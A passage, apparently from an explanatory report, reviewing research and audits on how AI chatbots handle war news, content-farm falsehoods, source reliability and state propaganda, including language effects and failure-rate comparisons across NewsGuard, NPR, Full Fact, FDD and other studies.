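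Post-training could also contribute. Gemini's reasoning repeatedly mentioned that it might be in a test, which suggests that it may have learned to be suspicious from artificial test scenarios. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether Google's efforts to protect it against prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the model, have made it distrust strange information.

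Some scepticism is reasonable when a model can't search. Let *E* be an event and *Q* a user's question that assumes it happened. The odds that it did are

$$\frac{P(E \mid Q)}{P(\neg E \mid Q)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)} \times \frac{P(Q \mid E)}{P(Q \mid \neg E)}$$

Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the United States has captured Maduro. If people are 50 times as likely to ask about the capture when it has happened as when it hasn't, being asked should raise the model's estimate to about 34%. If false rumours are so common that people are only five times as likely to ask, the estimate should rise to about 5%. Neither estimate is low enough to justify answering "That didn't happen", though the denial is more understandable at 5%.

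Content farms could therefore cause both kinds of error. If the training text contains many false reports that leaders died or fell from power, along with fact-checks of those reports, a model could learn that such reports are usually false and be more likely to reject a true one. I don't know of any experiment that has tested this. Researchers could test it on an open model by choosing equally surprising events from after its cutoff, counting the forecasts of each in its training corpus, and asking the model about them with search switched off. If speculation has this effect, the model should more often deny the events with more forecasts.

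For now, I think missing information best explains the Maduro denials, and speculation in the training text is at most a contributing cause.

### Casualty figures in different languages

A model's account of a war can also depend on the language of the question. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. Each strike had a date, a place and a recorded death toll, so the questions tested factual recall.

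The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5's answers in the attackers' languages also more often denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Its Turkish answers repeatedly mentioned 13 Turkish captives who had died in a cave in 2021. A smaller test of GPT-4 showed the same trends.

Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's estimates with Arabic news reports, which largely agreed with an academic database of conflict deaths. The model's figures were too high in both languages, even though the Hebrew ones were lower than the Arabic ones. They think the model mixed up individual strikes with deadlier, more famous ones or with totals for a whole war. For the Turkish strikes, they found a Turkish news report with a death toll in only one of 50 cases, which may explain why the model so often answered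 about another event.

The false numbers are therefore more likely to come from the training data than from later tuning, but mostly because of gaps in that data. A chatbot can give a wrong death toll even if its training data contained no false articles about the war, so the error alone doesn't show that a content farm supplied the number.

### Opinions about the war in Ukraine

Differences in attitude persist in newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. Half the statements took a pro-Russian view and half a pro-Ukrainian one. With 112 languages and ten repetitions, this produced 67,200 scores. For each language, the balance is

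$$B = \bar{y}_{\text{Russia}} - \bar{y}_{\text{Ukraine}}$$

where each *ȳ* is the average agreement with one side's statements. A balance of −100 would mean complete agreement with Ukraine's side and none with Russia's.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but by very different amounts. These differences partly matched political divisions between countries. When Chupilkin assigned the languages to countries, those whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to their GDP (a correlation of −0.71 among 41 donors) and to support it less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries).

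These statements express attitudes, not facts. One is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every event of the war. A model could become more favourable to Russia in Mandarin without believing that any invented strike happened.

Training text seems a more likely cause than tuning because models from three companies showed broadly similar patterns. This agrees with Waight and colleagues' findings on media freedom and national languages. But the companies may all do most of their tuning in English, and the effects of tuning may weaken in languages that the models handle less well. That could help explain why the answers in Sango were closest to neutral, but it doesn't explain the Russian or Mandarin answers well, because both languages have plenty of text. Chupilkin did not trace any of the differences to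 training documents. Some of the variation could also come from wording, because software both translated the statements and checked the translations.

### Do models favour their home countries?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, looked at the developer's nationality instead. In March 2025 they asked models from OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5, which is again a measure of attitudes. DeepSeek's model rated Xi Jinping higher than the others did, especially in Chinese, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did, so a simple preference for the home country doesn't fit the results.

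The researchers also told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard each leader, then asked whether they agreed with false stories. When told to regard a leader more favourably, the models agreed more with false stories that flattered that leader, such as one in which Vladimir Putin knelt before Xi. The effect was weaker and less consistent for unflattering stories. This test comes closer to measuring factual beliefs, but it doesn't show what the models believed without being told whom to like.

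Both training data and tuning probably affected DeepSeek's answers. Its high ratings of Western leaders seem to come from English-language text, since a Chinese company has little reason to add them deliberately. Its treatment of Xi seems more like a result of tuning. The model's reasoning described the subject as "highly sensitive" and included a plan to avoid commentary on domestic policies, and its answer then expressed support for Xi's leadership.

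One of the unflattering stories, similar to the rumours that content farms publish, was that the Chinese army had put Xi under house arrest in a coup. DeepSeek's model rejected it no matter how favourably or unfavourably the researchers told it to regard Xi. That was the right answer, but the model may have given it because its developer had made criticism of Xi off limits. If so, it might also reject a true report of a coup.

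## How models weigh reports and sources placed in front of them

A chatbot that can search doesn't have to guess about events after its cutoff, but its answer depends on how much weight it gives each page it finds. State-media articles about disputed territories often pulled models' answers away from Wikipedia's, but the outlet and the content changed together, so we can't tell from that test which one mattered. Five other experiments, none of them about wars, come closer to separating the two. In most of them, researchers kept a claim the same and changed its source, wording or number of copies.

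### One figure from one news site

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. After each answer, they told the model that a news site "said the answer is" some figure and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They used 132 real sites, chosen so that reliable and unreliable ones were equally popular, and ran nearly 670,000 trials.

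Let *T* be the true answer, *P*₁ the model's first answer, *C* the site's claim and *P*₂ the model's answer after reading the claim. Two quantities describe each trial:

$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2| \qquad I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

Δ is how far the model moved. *I* is how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer, and it is negative if the claim is further away. With *R* for the site's reliability rating, the two main measures are

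$$\text{source discernment} = \rho(\Delta, R) \qquad \text{truth discernment} = \rho(\Delta, I)$$

Here *ρ* is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the largest changes always go with the best sources or claims, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Suppose a model is asked how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. The true answer is 40, and the model first answers 50. If a site gives 80, *I* is 10 − 40 = −30, so the model should hardly change its answer. It changes it to 55, so Δ is 5. In a second trial the site gives 40, so *I* is 10, and the model adopts that figure, so Δ is 10. The model changed its answer more for the better claim, so these two trials raise truth discernment. To raise source discernment, it would have to change its answer more for a figure from a reliable site than for the same figure from an unreliable one.

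Source discernment, measured as a correlation, was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Because answers of very different sizes could obscure a correlation, the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in 51–52% of these pairs, with ties counted as half. This means that, per 100 pairs, the more reliable site came out ahead in only two to four more pairs than it came out behind.

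Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, the best of the 13 models. A model that copied every claim would usually score below zero. In the Haiti example, it would move by 30 for the false claim and by only 10 for the true one. Copying may explain Claude's score, since Claude abandoned 47% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 8% for GPT-5.

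Models whose first answer was wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%). But only about a fifth of the claims were true, so models should do better on pages where most figures are right.

Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. All the models responded more to a site's popularity, measured by links between sites, than to its reliability. Both correlations were weak (0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability), so a content farm would lose almost nothing by having a poor reliability rating.

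A model might reasonably discount a user's remark about what a site said, whatever the site, because it is hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told two of the models that they had searched the web and verified the site's claim, or showed them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed close to zero in both cases.

Prompting models to rate the site's reliability before answering raised source discernment to about 0.09. The models were only moderately good at rating sites (their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones) and only moderately consistent in using those ratings (the sizes of their changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings). Asking models to check whether their first answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment. A prompt that described the task as weighing old and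 new evidence improved source discernment but also made models give up correct answers more often.

The questions covered trivia, common knowledge, opinion polls and national statistics. That format could include a death toll, but not whether a strike destroyed a port. Models made the best use of outside claims on subjects where their first answers were already accurate (a correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and dataset). This suggests a problem for war news, because models most need other sources for events after their training cutoff, about which they have the least information.

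### What "someone said" is worth

Content farms often cite no source, or only an unnamed channel. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models give less weight to an anonymous report than to a plain fact. Each item described an everyday scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. The model then saw an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

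Jhang measured how far the sentences moved the model's estimate in the right direction:

$$s = \frac{p_{+} - p_{-}}{2}$$

Here *p*₊ is the probability a model gives after a supporting sentence and *p*₋ the probability it gives after an opposing one. If the probability is 80% after the first and 30% after the second, *s* is 25 points.

The test covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sentences saying that the model had "learned" something moved its estimates by 16 to 29 points. Changing the wording to "someone said" reduced that movement in 13 configurations by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or between about a tenth and just over a third. The other two, GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen model, showed no clear reduction.

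Whether that is too little depends on how reliable the speaker is. Suppose the speaker is right with probability *r*, and a false report would leave the estimate where it started. The report should then move the estimate by *r* times as much as the fact would:

$$s_{\text{reported}} = r \times s_{\text{learned}}$$

If a fact stated outright moves an estimate by 25 points, the same fact should move it by 20 when reported by a speaker who is right 80% of the time, and by 12.5 when the speaker is right half the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved by 25.3 points for facts and about 19.9 for reports, as if the speaker were right 79% of the time. That much trust might suit a friend describing a party, but it would be far too generous for a channel that invents strikes. Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be, because the prompts contained nothing about the speaker's record and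 the dataset records only whether a sentence should raise or lower the estimate, with no human estimates for comparison.

Reports also moved estimates in the wrong direction more often, with the share rising from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In one item about two college football players, a Gemma model's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when it "learned" that the players were ten years old, but rose to 100% when someone said so. People sometimes say "someone said" to hint that they don't believe a claim, and Jhang suggests that models may have learned this. But part of the increase could be chance, because the model's estimates vary from one run to the next. When the average movement is smaller, this variation makes more of the individual movements go the wrong way.

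### A second copy counts for more than a second witness

Search results often disagree. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each table could name a source, which was a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. All the sources were fictional too, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them. The model had to choose between two answers, and the researchers measured how naming the sources changed the probability of the first:

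$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

For example, if the probability of answer *A* rises from 50% without sources to 65% when a newspaper supports it and an individual supports the other answer, *SP* is 15 points.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Overall, they gave the most weight to government agencies, followed by newspapers, and the least to individuals and social media users. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also had more influence, consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding about popularity.

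This order seems sensible for a date of birth, but it could mislead a model about a war. A model following it would favor an army's claim to have captured a village over a resident's video of the defenders still holding it, because the army is a government source and the resident is a social media user, even though the army has an interest in being believed. The fictional agencies in the experiment had nothing to gain from a false answer.

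Schuster and colleagues then showed one social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once. Every model switched to the social media user's answer. The repetition changed *SP* by 30 points on average. Identical tables from two different users changed it by 34 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the change was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government's answer.

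So the models gave weight to how often the text appeared and little to how many people vouched for it. They should do the reverse. Suppose a site is three times as likely to report a strike that happened as one that didn't. If the strike starts at even odds, one report raises its probability to 75%. Reports from three sites that each check for themselves raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3³), a probability of about 96%. If two of the sites copy the first, the probability should stay at 75%, because they would have published the story whether or not it was true.

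A search for news of the port might return one newspaper report and nine versions of a content farm's article. This resembles the test with two social media users, except that there are more copies and their wording differs. Schuster and colleagues tested only identical tables. Rewritten articles might influence models less than identical copies if models respond to repeated words, or more if models treat them as independent reports.

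Removing duplicates before the model reads them would solve the problem in the experiment, but this is harder on the web. A search tool can easily drop exact copies, but it could miss thorough rewrites, as MinHash does. It could also drop a second newspaper's report that confirmed the first, because two accurate reports of the same strike contain much the same facts.

Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources disagreed, the effect of repetition fell by 78%, from 33 points to 7, even though the training had included neither kind of source. Nobody has shown that this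 works with ordinary web pages.

Most models also gave little weight to the option of not choosing. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an answer, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even though the tables offered no way to tell which answer was right. Early reports of a strike often give readers no way to tell which account is right either.

### When the only source is a bad one

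If a content farm has invented a strike, there may be no newspaper report of it. This creates a data void, where so few reliable pages exist that unreliable ones dominate the search results. The first task in *The SMeL Test* recreates this situation by giving a model one untrustworthy page about an invented government agency, crime or natural disaster, along with 15 irrelevant pages. The untrustworthy page imitated fan fiction, a post on the anonymous forum 4chan or an unattributed conspiratorial text. The researchers told the model to ignore any source that wasn't clearly trustworthy and to answer "I don't know" if it had nothing reliable.

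In the second task, the model also saw a page in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times or Wikipedia that gave a slightly different figure. In the third, it had to write a factual summary from a reliable page and an unreliable one that contained different information. The ranges below cover the different kinds of page.

| Model | Used the bad page when it was the only source | Answered wrongly when a reliable page contradicted it | Used the bad page in a summary |
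|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

The last two columns also include Reddit-style pages, which models relied on more than the other bad sources. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally did better when two pages conflicted. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones in the same family. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

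The models could identify unreliable pages. Gemini's plan for one summary described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but the final text included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction. On another question, two articles disagreed about the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy than the other, but still answered that it didn't know. The test counts this as an error, though this answer does much less harm than repeating the false detail.

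A content farm is harder to spot than fan fiction because it imitates news. The researchers also paired real Reuters articles with real articles from unreliable sites and added a small contradictory detail to each. GPT-4o answered 29% of these questions wrongly, compared with an average of 20% on the generated pages. For Gemini, the share rose from 9% to 24%, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The articles' similar style may explain the worse results, although the added details were so trivial that no reader would need a reliable source for them.

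### The name at the top of the page

*Brand-as-Memory* tested whether an outlet's name matters more than the evidence in its article. The researchers showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that can read images. They used eight outlets, from The New York Times and Reuters to The Sun and the National Enquirer, and two versions of each article that contained the same facts. One version cited named people and public records, while the other used sensational phrasing and attributed its claims to anonymous "sources".

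The researchers compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" when they asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and fitted the equation

$$\text{credibility} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{outlet}}\,\tau + \beta_{\text{content}}\,e$$

where *τ* is 1 for a reputable outlet and −1 for a less reputable one, and *e* is 1 for good sourcing and −1 for poor sourcing. In the main model, a version of Qwen with seven billion parameters, the coefficients were 2.92 for the outlet and 1.62 for the content. The outlet therefore counted about 1.8 times as much. A poorly sourced article from a reputable outlet had about an 83% chance of a "Yes", while a well-sourced one from a less reputable outlet had about 27%.

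The same model could recognise good sourcing. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific named sources, its answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet. Telling it to judge by the evidence and disregard the outlet reduced the gap between the two groups of outlets by 89%.

The outlet mattered more than the content in five of the seven models. In four, the outlet's web address alone was enough to outweigh the content. Naming an authority in the text had almost no effect in any model. A content farm that copied a newspaper's masthead could therefore gain much more than one that only mentioned an official.

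However, the main question was about the source, and an outlet's name is good evidence about that. The models still preferred reputable outlets under other prompts, but the size of the preference varied with the wording. *Brand-as-Memory* doesn't test whether a model would accept a claim in the article, such as a report that a port had been destroyed. Its eight outlets are also famous, while a new content farm has no reputation for a model to recall.

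### Why the experiments disagree

Sources seem to hardly matter in one experiment and to matter more than the evidence in another. Much of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed.

| Experiment | Sources compared | Competing account | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 132 real news sites | Only the model's own first answer | Give a number |
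| Jhang | "You learned" and "someone said" | None | Estimate a probability |
| Schuster and colleagues | Fictional institutions and individuals | A second table | Choose one of two answers |
| *The SMeL Test*, first task | Obviously unreliable pages | None | Answer or decline |
| *The SMeL Test*, second task | A reliable and an unreliable page | A second page | Answer a question |
| *Brand-as-Memory* | Eight famous outlets | None | Judge the source's credibility |

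Models can recognise some differences between sources much more easily than others. A model needs no special knowledge to tell a government agency from a social media user, and its training data probably contains thousands of references to The New York Times. Many of the 132 news sites are obscure, and the models' ratings of them were only moderately accurate. Content farms probably resemble the obscure sites more than the famous outlets.

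The experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so even a slight preference for one source shows up. Ashkinaze and colleagues recorded a single number, which may stay the same even if the model becomes slightly less sure. This difference can't explain the whole gap between their results, because the models often changed their numbers, and the changes had little to do with the site's reliability.

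The presence of a competing account seems to matter most. *The SMeL Test* shows this with the same models and kinds of page. o3 almost always repeated a bad source that stood alone, but it was usually right when a reliable page contradicted that source. This suggests models use what they know about sources mainly to choose between answers, and seldom to reject the only answer available. It would also explain why the sources clearly affected the choice between two tables but had almost no effect when a single site offered a figure.

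Larger models had stronger and more accurate preferences among the outlets in *Brand-as-Memory*, but they were no better at adjusting a number to the reliability of its source. Knowing more about outlets evidently doesn't make a model use that knowledge. Models can also learn in training to absorb more from text with some source labels than from text with others, but this doesn't necessarily make them more careful with a page they find through search.

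*Brand-as-Memory* treats a model's reliance on the outlet as a fault, while Ashkinaze and colleagues fault models for not relying on it. Both can be right, because how much the outlet should count depends on what other evidence the model has. The outlet's name should matter less when an article cites records that anyone can check than when it reports a strike and cites nobody, since the outlet's track record may then be all the model has to go on. Telling a model to judge only by the evidence could therefore help with a well-documented story from a little-known site but do harm with an unsourced one.

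For a search tool, finding one reliable page may help more than telling the model to be careful. In the experiments, a reliable page that contradicted the false one prevented most errors, as long as copies of the false page didn't outnumber it. A newspaper that blocks a chatbot's search crawler may therefore be withholding the page that would have led the model to reject a content farm's story.

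## What audits of public chatbots find

In the controlled tests of source weighing, researchers gave models a table, a page or a single figure. A public chatbot picks its own search results, and its developer can change it overnight, so auditors question the finished product and grade its answers. The failure rates they have published since 2025 range from 5% to 90%, mostly because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures. The audits tested state propaganda and viral falsehoods, some of which people probably posted for money. None looked specifically at content-farm stories about wars, so the results apply to those stories only to the extent that chatbots treat all these kinds of text alike.

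### Asking about stories known to be false

NewsGuard runs a long series of such audits. In each round, its analysts take ten false claims from the company's catalogue and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. They ask whether the claim is true (the "innocent" prompt), ask for details as if it were true ("leading"), and ask for text that would spread it ("malign actor"). Under the rules in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it urges caution, and an answer that declines to judge counts as a non-response.

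In January 2026, eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May, but its report of the result is available only on request.

The rate varies between rounds. It was 28% in June 2025 (94 of 330 answers; NewsGuard, 2025), 20% in July (NewsGuard, *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), and 35% in August, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025).

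Ten claims are too few to support that headline. If chatbots fall for some claims more often than others, and the rates for individual claims have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten claims has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. The standard error of the difference between two rounds is then about 9 points. Differences of up to 17 points could easily be chance, including both the jump from July to August and the apparent doubling. The 20-point figure is a guess, but testing more chatbots on the same ten claims wouldn't make up for having so few claims.

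NewsGuard also reports a "fail rate" that counts non-responses as failures. It was 40% in June 2025, when the claims tested included several about the war between Israel and Iran. If someone asks about a strike reported that morning, "I can't confirm that" may be the best available answer, and it is better than confirming a strike that didn't happen.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these audits. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises custom tests for AI companies and access to the catalogue of claims. The company has tested two of its own data products as a remedy for Russian propaganda in chatbots.

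In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a test without the malign prompts (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

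On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to reject the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed anything mixed as muddled. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph.

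NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer failed only if it never challenged the story. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Bing showed a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its poor result rests on a small sample.

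NPR competes with chatbots for news audiences, but its findings favoured the chatbots, so this competing interest doesn't seem to have distorted the results. NewsGuard supplied both the stories and the fact-checks that NPR graded against.

### Neutral questions before the fact-check exists

When a user reads a content farm's story on the day it appears, no fact-check of it exists yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests roughly this situation. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards.

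Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several involved more than one model. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

Most of the errors concern pictures and videos. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT matched the same clip to a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Another Gemini model called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

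Chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published a fact-check. Every model that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight as real later corrected itself. Grok cited Full Fact when it changed its answer about a fake scene of burning ambulances, as did a Gemini model that had wrongly described the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in Parliament. But Grok still treated as genuine a faked photograph of a human chain around a power plant in Iran. Other outlets may also have published corrections in the meantime, so Full Fact's articles may not account for all of the changes.

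OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the interfaces meant for software developers instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already available, so we can learn little from it about the first hours of a rumour. OpenAI also made a more serious objection, that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Some models may therefore have been guessing about pictures they couldn't open.

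Full Fact also has an interest in the outcome, since it is developing a benchmark for chatbots and argues that they can't replace fact-checkers.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used ordinary news questions instead of starting from false claims. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded roughly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. The journalists were judging products that use their employers' work and may take their audience, but they could also recognise distortions of their own reporting better than most people.

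### Counting links to propaganda

Some auditors pay more attention to the pages a chatbot cites than to its answers. In October and November 2025, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran, asked ChatGPT, Claude and an old version of Gemini roughly 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. They ended each question with "Cite your sources." According to FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), 57% of the responses cited "state-aligned propaganda".

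Much of that figure depends on Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, which the chatbots cited 228 times. FDD reports that they directed users to it 52% of the time across all the questions. Counting it as state-aligned is defensible, because Qatar provides most of its funding, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also classed it as controlled. But calling every Al Jazeera article propaganda is a much stronger claim. FDD also introduces the results as propaganda serving US adversaries' interests, although the outlets include those of Turkey, a NATO member, and Qatar, which hosts a large American base.

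The results for Russian sources are more relevant to false war stories. The Pravda network or the Russian state news agency TASS appeared in citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. When asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited a Pravda page, although a Google search for the same words returned no Pravda pages in the first 100 results.

A chatbot can cite a page without endorsing it. FDD acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited, but worries that users who follow the links will find more extreme material. In its main example, ChatGPT answered that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, while the headlines of two cited pages gave 70% and 81%. The headline figures included no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which are wider categories than military control, so all three figures could be accurate.

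An AI answer may cite sources that don't support it. According to NPR, research from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which both studies and campaigns against disinformation, got a much lower rate with a narrower definition. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that almost a fifth of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. According to The Insider, the share was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, but 10% or less for questions about war crimes or refugees. The chatbots may have cited Russian sources less often on war crimes because there is plenty of independent reporting on that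 subject.

The British think tank Demos examined whether chatbots cited a bad source and how they used it. It took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The European Union and the United States have both sanctioned the group, whose stories include one that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Demos put questions based on the claims to five models in English, German and French, and collected 3,000 responses, according to Miller's *AI Manipulation*.

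Nilsson-Julien (2026), writing for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that in 16.6% of responses the model endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without revealing that the group was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The failure rate is therefore 16.6%, or 47.5% if omitting the sanctions also counts as a failure. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group as evidence for the story about human meat, which is a failure under either definition. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model and had offered it only to developers.

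Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users in the EU access to content from banned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This matters for enforcing sanctions, but a user who asks to read RT and receives an RT article hasn't been misled about its source.

### Why the rates differ so much

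How an audit defines failure can change its result more than which chatbot it tests. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but only about 36% contained a factual error, which is the figure an auditor interested in false beliefs would report.

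Chatbots also cite Russian state sources more often when questions are leading. In the ISD audit, they did so in just over 10% of responses to neutral questions and about a quarter of responses to malicious ones, according to Odessa Journal. A question that assumes a port was destroyed also uses the same words as the content farm's pages, so the search tool tends to find them. The model may then accept the premise even if the pages are inconclusive.

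NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls the company's leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because real people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to write propaganda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to average the results with those from neutral prompts. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 25% of answers to leading ones and 50% of answers to malign ones. The average is about 28%, but someone asking a neutral question faces a 10% risk, and a propagandist requesting an article already knows the claim is false.

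When NewsGuard audited Claude in 2026, it reported results for typical users separately. According to NewsGuard's *Reports*, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it did so. NewsGuard's other tests produced higher rates. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, repeated about half of the state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war that NewsGuard put to it.

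Leading chatbots also spread pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%). One of the questions was how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, asked in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about such a petition in English, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. These two answers came from different chatbots, so language may not explain the difference between them.

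*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit in seven languages, found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. The developer's country may also matter. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). These figures include non-responses, so some failures could be refusals to discuss a sensitive subject.

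Most of these auditors start with claims they know to be false, which means their rates don't apply to ordinary questions about the news. If *s* is the share of users' questions that touch on a false story in circulation, and *f* is the rate at which chatbots repeat such stories, the share of all answers that repeat one is

$$s \times f$$

If *f* is 28%, the product of *f* and *s* is 0.28% when one question in a hundred touches on a false story, and 5.6% when one in five does, as could happen in the first days of a war. Google objected that *s* is low when it told NPR that the test questions were "rare". Only the AI companies have the records to estimate *s*.

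A chatbot that rejects every claim would score well on these audits, as it would on collections of fact-checks. The audits would catch a mistake such as ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture only if they also included true stories that sound as unlikely as the false ones.

### Flooding or gaps

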